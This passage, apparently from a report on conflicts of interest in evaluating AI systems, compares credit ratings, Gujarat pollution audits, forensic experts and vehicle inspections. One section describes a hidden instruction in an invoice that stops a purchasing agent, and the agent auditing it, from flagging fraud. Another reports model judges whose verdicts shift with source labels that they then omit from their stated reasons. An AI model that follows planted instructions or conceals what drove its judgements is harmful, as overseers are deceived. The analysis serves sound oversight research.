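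### Shopping among honest evaluators

A developer can also get a flattering report even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose N evaluators test the same model, and each result equals the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error. The developer publishes only the highest result.

The highest of N errors is below x only if all N of them are. If F(x) is the probability that a single error is below x, the probability that the highest is below x is F(x) to the power N. The average highest error is the bias in the published score, which is about 0.85 standard deviations for three evaluators, 1.54 for ten and 2.04 for thirty. If the true score is 60 and the standard deviation is 4 points, the developer will on average publish 63.4 with three evaluators, 66.2 with ten and 68.2 with thirty.

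Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts, so shopping does not require a large market. With only two evaluators, the bias is 0.56 standard deviations. A reader who sees one score and assumes it was the only one cannot correct for this, because subtracting the average bias requires knowing how many results there were and how noisy they are.

The calculation assumes that evaluators make independent errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bias falls by about 30%, because errors that all evaluators share don't change which score is most favorable to the developer. The public may still be misled, since every score, published or not, may be wrong in the same direction.

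In 2009, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that the growing complexity of securities triggered the inflation of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so the conflict of interest could not by itself explain why the upward bias appeared so late. Honest agencies give similar ratings to a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by shopping for the highest one. Ratings of a complicated bond are noisier and may differ widely, which makes shopping more worthwhile. By the same reasoning, shopping should be worst for new AI capabilities that nobody yet knows how to measure.

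*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models shading and shopping together. An issuer sells an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A rating agency receives an imperfect private signal of the investment's quality and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the proposal and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand this conflict of interest, while others trust whatever rating they see.

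No issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so an agency that honestly reports a bad signal always loses its fee. This resembles the retention inequality with q equal to 1. The agency inflates its ratings when the fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation, and that damage occurs only if the investment defaults. In a boom, fewer investments default and more investors are trusting, so inflating ratings becomes more attractive.

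With a second agency, the issuer can shop for the better rating. If each agency's signal is right 80% of the time, a bad investment has a 20% chance of a good rating from one honest agency, but a 36% chance of at least one good rating from two. The issuer publishes the good rating and may then set a price that only trusting investors will pay, which keeps investors who understand the conflict out of the market and wastes the second agency's information. Bolton and colleagues found that two honest agencies could therefore serve the market worse than one, although they were still better than a single agency that inflated its ratings.

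In the model in *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010), competition makes the rating agencies themselves more likely to inflate ratings. Encouraging more firms to enter AI evaluation could therefore backfire if developers can still choose among them and hide unwelcome results.

Shopping for ratings does harm only if readers are too trusting. If everyone assumed that an unpublished rating was a bad one, an issuer would gain nothing by hiding it. Bolton and colleagues also assumed that investors can always tell, after a default, whether the agency lied, and in their main model they set the cost of a lost reputation by assumption. At least for AI, both assumptions make reputation look like a stronger safeguard than it is. After an evaluator reports that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, years may pass without clear evidence of whether the report was right.

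In this model, paying the agency in advance, whatever it finds, removes its reason to inflate ratings, but the issuer can still shop for a favorable one unless agencies must publish every rating they produce. Advance payment also weakens the agency's incentive to do careful work, so Bolton and colleagues wanted someone to oversee its methods.

Even if publication were compulsory, a developer could still choose the evaluator likely to give the most favorable result before any testing starts. If three evaluators had each adopted a different one of METR's three rules for scoring cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, a developer could have predicted which would report the lowest capability and hired only that one, leaving no unpublished report to disclose. A developer that privately tests many model versions on a public leaderboard has a similar opportunity, but it chooses among its own models instead of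 among evaluators.

### Shared blind spots

An honest evaluator that publishes everything can still miss a fault. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) study audits of AI agents in which the auditor also uses an AI agent. If both agents run on the same underlying model, they may miss the same things. For example, a supplier could hide an instruction in an invoice that stops a purchasing agent from flagging it, and the same instruction may well deceive the agent that audits the purchases.

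Suppose two checkers each miss a proportion p of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. If the misses were independent, both would miss a fault with probability p². Correlation adds the covariance of the two misses, which for equal miss rates is ρ × p × (1 − p). The probability that both miss is therefore

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, the first checker misses 100. An independent second checker would catch 90 of those, while a correlated one would catch only 45. Testing the auditor on its own would not reveal the difference, because it would miss 10% of faults in either case.

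Adding checkers does not help much if their opinions are correlated. In survey statistics, n opinions with a correlation of ρ between each pair carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of checkers can provide more information than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study by Guneet Kohli in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided roughly as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring text, so the figure may not apply to audits.

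Using different models reduces the problem without eliminating it. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later theory explained such results by the difficulty of particular inputs, since programmers working separately can make mistakes on the same ones.

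Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that a single "independent" label is too coarse, and grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three axes. The principal axis concerns who controls the auditor. The substrate axis concerns the technical components an AI system depends on, including its model, tools and safeguards. The evidence axis concerns who could have altered the records without detection.

| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
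|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, prompts, safeguards and tools | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed records with an outside witness, which reveal later changes |
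| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, or fixed rules that anyone can rerun | Records from hardware that certifies which code ran, which also reveal fabrication at the source |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor that used the auditee's own model to read the agent's account of itself would therefore get a 0, even if a regulator had appointed it. METR does not fit neatly on the principal axis, because OpenAI effectively chose it but apparently did not pay it. It seems to fall between grades 2 and 3, and its dependence on OpenAI for access is a reason to put it nearer 2.

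Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how many faults different audits would find and report. In their model, an outside firm that uses the auditee's model family reports 8.9% of the faults the agent missed, in the kind of fault it handles worst. An internal team with a different AI system and tamper-proof records reports 51.6%. They assumed that the internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches and the paid outside firm 90%. The outside firm would report more faults than the internal team only if the internal team reported fewer than about one in ten of those it caught.

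That result is a useful warning against equating independence with being outside the company, but it depends on parameter values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose and nobody has measured. Under a less favourable assumption about the different AI system, the internal team's figure falls to 30.6%. The model also leaves out false alarms and any faults that human auditors find for themselves. None of the three axes covers who wrote the criteria. As Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, an audit can score highly on all three and still address the wrong questions.

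### Evidence that could refute the models

The retention model predicts that evaluators will be most lenient towards the clients that provide the largest share of their income or access, and stricter where others are likely to check their work. Experiments can vary both conditions. If evaluators reached the same conclusions whether a developer or a third party had chosen and paid them, that would be evidence against the model, because a developer that cannot dismiss an evaluator has little to threaten it with. DeAngelo's version also predicts that larger firms will misreport less often, while Simunic and Stein expected size not to affect deliberate misreporting.

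If shopping is the only problem, reports should be accurate on average, counting those that clients never published. The gap between published and unpublished results should also widen as products become harder to assess, and products with one published rating should turn out worse than those with several. If the unpublished reports are also too favourable, that would suggest shading. Credit rating records allow some of these comparisons.

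To test for shared blind spots, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting known faults in AI agents and auditing them with increasingly different systems. If an auditor on the same model caught as many of the agent's misses as one from another vendor, varying the underlying model (the substrate axis) would have little value. Larger panels could also show why reviewers miss the same faults. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation between their misses is 0.44. A panel of nine reviewers on the same model would still miss about 4.6% of faults if that model always misses certain ones, but could miss fewer than 1% if some faults are merely harder than others.

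## Experiments on auditors and conflicts of interest

The retention model predicts that an evaluator will report more honestly if the company cannot dismiss it and if somebody checks its work. Ordinary records are a poor test of this because companies and evaluators choose each other, so a lenient report may come from a lenient evaluator or from a strict one under pressure. An experimenter can separate these explanations by randomly deciding who works for whom and on what terms. The most thorough experiment of this kind took place in factories in western India.

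### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The court that set up the scheme recognized this conflict of interest, so it required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to decertify anyone who filed a false report.

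These safeguards did little. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant would have cost around 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors probably did not take all the samples they reported. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the results were unreliable.

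With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement in an experiment covering all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. Each plant under the new rules had to use a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

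Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. These back-checks found that 56% of readings met the legal limit, but auditors had falsely reported a further 29% as compliant. The false readings tended to be just below the limit, where a plant is unlikely to attract a regulator's attention. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

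The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%, but did not end them. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of their particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in back-checks.

Nine firms worked under both sets of rules at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant under the new rules than at a plant that had hired it. So the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the scheme, or from the kind of selection that Bourdieu saw in Gautier's career. Duflo and colleagues also compared auditors' readings directly with back-checks, which were available for far fewer plants. The difference within firms was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

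Plants responded to the more honest audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%. Plants seem to have cleaned up where an honest report would have put them at risk of punishment. The size of the average reduction is less certain, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard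 deviations. Still, these audits were more than a ritual in Power's sense, because plants changed their behavior in response.

### The parts of the Gujarat reform

In the retention inequality, random assignment and central payment lowered the chance that an honest report would lose the client, while back-checks raised the chance that a false one would be exposed. Duflo and colleagues introduced these changes together, along with a higher fee, so the effect of each cannot be estimated from the experiment. They judged 473 plants too few to test the changes separately.

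The evidence on the effects of individual parts of the new rules is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after falling for most of a year. The bonus was not randomised, so something else could have caused the jump, but it would have had to change at those plants at the same time. Back-checks may also have had their own effect, since auditors at plants under the old rules reported more accurately if a back-check had recently reached one of their clients. Extra income alone is unlikely to have made auditors more accurate, because firms that worked under both sets of rules had the extra income and still misreported for the clients that had hired them.

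No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or the central fund, the parts that most directly concern independence. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. An assigned auditor could still sell a plant a favourable report if nobody repeated the measurements, and back-checks would be less effective if auditors needed a reputation for leniency to win clients. The experiment therefore supports proposals to pool fees or assign AI auditors only if someone also repeats some of the tests.

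It also has little bearing on who should write the criteria, because the regulator had set the limits, and auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same methods. An auditor who invented readings still could not replace a pollutant with one more likely to meet its limit.

Gujarat was also an extreme case. The usual price of an audit there didn't cover the cost of measurement, which left more room for improvement than in a market staffed by careful specialists. The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

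### Forensic experts who scored the same files

Some of the Gujarat auditors must have known they were making numbers up. Few people suspect AI evaluators of anything so crude, so it matters whether a conflict of interest also biases professionals who are trying to do the job properly.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested this on American psychologists and psychiatrists who assess offenders for the courts. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 of them accepted free training in return for scoring case files at $100 each, and 108 came back three weeks later to score them. A lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. All then scored the same files from old cases.

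The experts used two instruments. On the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), they rated 20 traits and behaviours, including whether the offender was glib or superficially charming, for a maximum score of 40. The Static-99R estimates the risk of another sexual offence mostly from facts on file, such as age and earlier convictions.

On the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than experts who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect for such a short meeting. Murrie and colleagues also compared every possible pair of opposing experts, as a court might hear them. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher than the defence's expert. Ordinary measurement error would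 produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs.

Scores on the Static-99R were less biased. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side* (2013) reports that the difference between the groups was statistically significant in only one of four cases. Still, the prosecution's expert scored the offender higher by more than two standard errors in 18% to 20% of pairs. Precise criteria seem to have reduced the experts' bias considerably without eliminating it.

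Precise scoring rules can also shift bias to the interpretation of the score. To interpret a Static-99R score, an expert compares it with reoffending rates in a group of past offenders, and must choose among several such groups. Caroline Chevalier and colleagues surveyed 109 experts about this step. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting practices that made the risk look as low as possible, according to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*. AI evaluators face a similar choice when they agree on how many tasks a model completed but must still decide how to treat the ones where it cheated.

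The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody assigned these experts to a side, and people who already think most offenders pose little risk may get more work from the defence. The experiment, however, had no neutral group, so it is unclear whether the prosecution's experts scored too high or the defence's too low. Both groups also received the same fee and a friendly talk from a lawyer, so feeling part of a team may have mattered more than the money.

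Later experiments have given less clear results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told each of them that the defence, the victim's side or the court had hired them. The groups' ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly, but those who believed the defence had hired them put more weight on evidence against the child's statement than those on the victim's side did. Having half of the participants compare rival explanations in a structured table did not significantly reduce this bias.

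Otzipka and Volbert had fewer participants than their planned minimum of 206, so they may have missed a modest effect on the ratings. They also cite an earlier experiment by Arbiyah and colleagues in which letters from opposing sides produced no allegiance. The evidence therefore does not show that every expert leans towards whoever hired them. But if the 2026 result holds, checking an evaluator's verdict would not be enough to rule out bias, because the bias could lie in which evidence the report emphasises.

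### Bias that evaluators do not notice

Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the experts their scores. According to Pacific Standard, few seem to have thought the result applied to them. Public-sector experts thought private practitioners were the ones at risk, while older experts and newcomers suspected each other.

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) propose a theory of "moral seduction" that would explain this. They argue that professionals make a series of small, defensible concessions to a client, rarely facing one clear choice between honesty and a fee, and often do not realise how compromised they have become.

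*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment that tested whether bias is unconscious by measuring what people believed as well as what they reported. Participants acting as auditors read the same information about a fictional company and advised either its seller or a buyer on what it was worth. The experimenters then asked for their private estimates of its true value and offered a reward for coming close to the judgement of impartial experts. Although the participants no longer had a reason to favour their clients, the private estimates of the sellers' auditors were still 30% higher on average than those of the buyers' auditors.

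The same article describes a test in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Although no fee was at stake, auditors who had been asked to imagine that the company was their client were on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts complied with accounting rules.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which affiliation with an interested party swayed participants' public statements and private judgements, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. Because the two agreed, Moore and colleagues concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments. The retention model does not cover such people, and a larger penalty for shading their assessments may not change what they write.

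Bazerman and Moore went further, arguing that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial. Duflo and colleagues treated their own experiment partly as a test of that claim, and the Gujarat auditors became much more accurate when their incentives changed. The two findings are compatible if the Gujarat auditors were mostly falsifying readings on purpose and the laboratory participants were mostly deceiving themselves, because incentives work better on deliberate falsification than on unconscious bias. Incentives might also reduce unconscious bias by making people check their work, but the laboratory rewards were small, and no one has shown how much a larger reward would improve accuracy.

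### When disclosure makes advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure. Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI auditors to disclose their financial and advisory ties. The assumption is that readers who know about a tie will adjust for it.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested that assumption with jars of coins and nearly 150 students. Estimators saw a jar briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jar closely and suggested a value to the estimators. The experimenters paid some advisers when the estimator guessed accurately and others when the estimator guessed high. When advisers gained from high guesses, the experimenters told only some of the estimators about this incentive.

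Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who gained when estimators guessed high suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret and about $24 if it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice, but not enough. Their guesses averaged about $14 when advisers were paid for accuracy, $17 when the conflict was hidden and $18 when it was disclosed. Disclosure raised advisers' earnings and left estimators worse off.

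Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect the estimator to discount their advice. They may also feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the estimator has been warned. Their later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), reports further experiments that supported both explanations. They also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side was a partial remedy. A second, disinterested estimate gives people some indication of how large a correction to make, which disclosure alone does not.

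Disclosure has worked better in other experiments. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. More of them declined it when they had to disclose it. This result may be more relevant to an AI evaluator that can refuse a developer's money, though the evaluator still needs access to the developer's model.

Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave the advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. The second finding is unlikely to carry over to AI evaluation, because the clients in the experiment wanted accurate advice, whereas a developer that hires an evaluator may prefer a favourable report.

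Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reviewed the disagreement over disclosure. Feedback, sanctions and professional norms seem to soften the harm in some experiments. But they argue that disclosure looks best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. It is seldom that obvious to someone reading an AI evaluation. A reader who learns that an evaluator used a developer's free computing still doesn't know how many points to subtract from a score. These experiments don't support secrecy either, since a hidden conflict also raised the estimators' guesses.

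### AI models in the auditor's role

Recent experiments have put AI models under the same kinds of pressure. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (October 2026), Wang had models play a senior associate on the team auditing a fictional manufacturer. Wang tested 12 model settings from four families, including GPT-6 and Claude 5.5. Each model estimated a disputed balance, such as the allowance for customers who would not pay. It then received a message saying that somebody thought the estimate was too high or too low, with no new evidence. Wang collected 9,050 responses to these messages.

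The models resisted pressure from the client fairly well but were less firm with colleagues. When the client's finance chief called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet never lowered it, although the smaller Claude Haiku did so in about a third of trials. An unsupported objection from the partner in charge shifted the average estimate significantly in nine of the 12 settings. One from a fellow senior associate did so in seven, or three after a correction for multiple tests. Some models moved only towards the more cautious figure. The models revised less when there was a hint of promotion or of a job with the client, which they described as a threat to their independence.

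A human auditor might well react differently to a job offer, since a model has no career to advance. Wang does not try to explain the models' behaviour. The models may have recognised a textbook ethics problem, in which case a less familiar form of pressure might work better. The result would also offer little reassurance if an evaluation firm's own managers were anxious to keep a client, because they could pass on the client's wishes as an internal review comment, the kind of pressure the models resisted least.

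Models that grade other models' work have a related weakness. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that ten models scored work higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, regardless of who had produced it. Without labels, the preference for their own work disappeared. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), irrelevant cues, including cues about a text's source, changed models' verdicts, and the models often left these cues out of their stated reasons. These unacknowledged shifts were larger for creative writing than for factual answers, much as the forensic experts' bias was larger on the PCL-R. Hiding the source is an easy precaution in both cases and probably more reliable than asking the judge whether the source mattered.

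### An experiment on human AI evaluators

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varied who chose or paid the people who evaluate AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still lists the effect of conflicts of interest on AI evaluators' judgements as a subject for research.

The Gujarat design would be difficult to copy because it needed hundreds of plants, and there are only a handful of frontier developers and a few dozen evaluation organisations. Back-checks would be easier to copy, provided the developer gave a second evaluator the same model version and conditions.

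The forensic experiment is a better template because it studies individual experts. Researchers could give a hundred evaluators the same records of a model's behaviour and tell half that the developer had hired them and the other half that an insurer had. The evaluators would choose the tests, the rule for scoring cheating and the passing threshold before they scored anything. If the two groups chose equally demanding criteria and reached similar conclusions, that would be evidence against much of the worry about who pays evaluators. If they differed only in their choice of criteria, precise scoring would offer little protection against the client's influence.

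Such an experiment would still last a day or two, and its participants would have nothing to lose. It could not reproduce several years of dependence on one developer for access, or the gradual concessions involved in moral seduction. Its results would therefore be a poor guide to the size of the bias in real evaluations. Long relationships could increase that bias, while public scrutiny could reduce it.

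## Field data from ratings, inspections and financial audits

Bond raters, vehicle inspectors, factory auditors and accountants have for decades worked for the people they judge, so their records cover the long relationships that experiments leave out. Because clients and evaluators usually choose each other, the most informative studies examine what happened when the payer or the number of competitors changed but the evaluator stayed the same.

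### Who pays for a bond rating

A credit rating is a grade, from AAA down to D, of how likely a borrower is to repay. Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. Between those dates, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this gap to test the effect of payment on ratings. Before the switch, S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved an issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

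S&P's ratings rose only where the fee was likely to be high or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating, which suggests that the fee influenced the ratings. If S&P had simply been too strict while investors were paying, its ratings should have risen for all kinds of bonds.

Investors also have a stake in ratings. Regulators let banks and insurers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so an investor who wants a risky bond's high yield may also want a generous rating for it. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. The paper is a draft and covers only one agency, but it suggests that changing who pays can replace one bias with another.

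### Competition among rating agencies

Moody's and S&P long dominated the American credit rating market. Between 1997 and 2007, a smaller agency, Fitch, went from issuing less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry to issuing about a third. Fitch grew more in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, could check whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings most in the industries where Fitch had gained most.

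In the main comparison, an increase of one standard deviation in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five. Controlling for each firm's finances and fixed characteristics reduced this to about one in nine and made the estimate less certain. Ratings also became worse at predicting default as Fitch's share rose. Firms with "junk" ratings were 7.7 times as likely as better-rated firms to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

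Ratings shopping cannot easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every publicly issued American corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer could add a Fitch rating but could not suppress a bad one from the other two. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, which weakened its reason to protect that reputation.

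In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this finding. They argue that unobserved differences between industries produced it, and they found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels after controlling for those differences. Evidence on government debt is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P's and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, another competitor, did. Becker and Milbourn also cite research in which competition improved the work of share analysts, who are paid indirectly by the investors who use their advice. Competition probably does more harm when the party being evaluated is the one paying.

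### Adjustments outside the rating model

Anyone rating a corporate bond can start from the company's published accounts. The collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) that banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis were much harder to rate. A CDO pools loans or bonds and divides the income into slices called tranches. Investors in the top tranche are paid first, so it can be rated AAA even if many of the underlying loans are risky. The rating agency had to decide how large that tranche could be, and the bank wanted it as large as possible.

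Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained the data that one leading agency had used to rate 916 CDOs, including its own model's results. The agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than the one calculated with its model. The 2009 working paper reports that 84% of the agency's adjustments to the model's results were upward and that the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share.

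The agency raised the AAA share most for the CDOs that did worst in the model. In the bottom fifth, 42.6% of a CDO's value qualified for AAA under the model, and the agency raised this to 69.4%. In the top fifth, 85.3% qualified, and the agency added almost nothing.

The agency also relaxed its threshold for AAA ratings, a stated limit on a tranche's probability of default. Only 1.4% of the AAA-rated CDOs that closed before April 2007 met this limit, and more than 90% met only the limit for AA, the next category down. From around 1 April 2007, most new CDOs complied exactly with the AAA limit. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its threshold, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, eight steps lower.

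Later downgrades were more severe for the CDOs that the analysts had adjusted most. If the analysts had improved on the model by using information it left out, those CDOs should have held up at least as well as the others. The manager's experience and extra protections such as insurance did not explain the adjustments either.

None of this proves that anyone lied. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, examined more than two million emails from the agencies, and Griffin and Tang describe the evidence of mishandling as mostly a few embarrassing messages. The analysts may have believed in each exception they made, as the theory of moral seduction predicts. This is still the clearest field evidence of evaluators bending a criterion. The model and the published threshold were reasonable, so an outsider who checked only those would have found little wrong.

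Competition between the agencies seems to have contributed. Banks had free access to the agencies' software and could often predict a rating before requesting it. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies made upward adjustments when their competitor used more lenient assumptions, and that AAA tranches with ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with only one. If banks had merely shopped for the best rating, the tranches with one rating should have defaulted more often, because the bank may have hidden a worse one. At least in this market, the agencies apparently lowered their standards to keep the business.

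### Drivers who can choose their inspector

Drivers in New York State choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can compete on leniency but not on price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. When these drivers leave, the garage also loses their repair business.

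Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle tests from 2007 to 2010 at more than 11,000 sites. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, from an average of 93%, or roughly one extra pass for every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. Sites that tested only their own fleets, such as those of police forces and utilities, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours, so crowded locations alone do not explain the result. The effect was also larger for cars whose onboard computers were easier to reset before a test. Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating from these patterns and did not observe it directly.

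The effect in New York may be small because its garages already faced plenty of competition. In Chile, about half of the local markets studied in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) had only one inspection company, and the government decided when another could enter. Barahona and colleagues tracked more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles before and after competitors entered. The pass rate at existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points after a competitor's entry. For emissions tests alone, it rose about 5 points from 90%, so the stations rejected only about half as many polluting cars.

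The rise was steepest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competing companies, they found almost no effect. Monitoring stations in markets with a new entrant recorded about 20% more air pollution, so the cars had probably not become cleaner.

The Chilean results also help separate the effect of drivers paying for inspections from the effect of drivers choosing who inspects them. Drivers paid both before and after a competitor arrived but could switch companies only afterwards, so the ability to switch seems to have caused most of the harm. Barahona and colleagues recommend either giving each market to one company, chosen by public tender, or assigning drivers to stations and charging them to switch.

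A stricter threshold may not help if inspectors can manipulate the reading. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

### Who pays for a factory audit, and who returns

In 2012 auditors certified that a Pakistani factory met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites the case as a reason to ask what influences such auditors.

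One study covered 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Western brands and other buyers usually commissioned the audits, but sometimes made the factory or its agent pay. The study compared different audits of the same factory, so its results can't be explained by bad factories tending to have a particular payer.

Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They reported 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid for the audit, and 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Each additional training course taken by the team's best-trained member was associated with about 0.14 more violations, or about one more for every seven courses. Teams with at least one woman also reported more violations than all-male teams. A graduate degree made no significant difference.

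Buyers usually decided who would pay, so the 8% mostly reflects payment without a free choice of auditor. It is much smaller than the effect of the combined reforms in Gujarat. But nobody re-inspected these factories, and a shorter list of violations may sometimes reflect better conditions. Short and colleagues allowed for the general decline in violations from one audit to the next, so better conditions are less likely to explain the 4% difference for returning auditors.

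Familiarity also seems to affect credit ratings. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer ties to a rating agency had better ratings but did not default less often than comparable firms, so the agency's knowledge of these firms evidently did not justify the better ratings.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014) cites the factory results in support of rotating auditors and stopping the organisations they audit from paying them. The case for training is just as good, and training faces less commercial resistance.

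### Enron and the rules that followed

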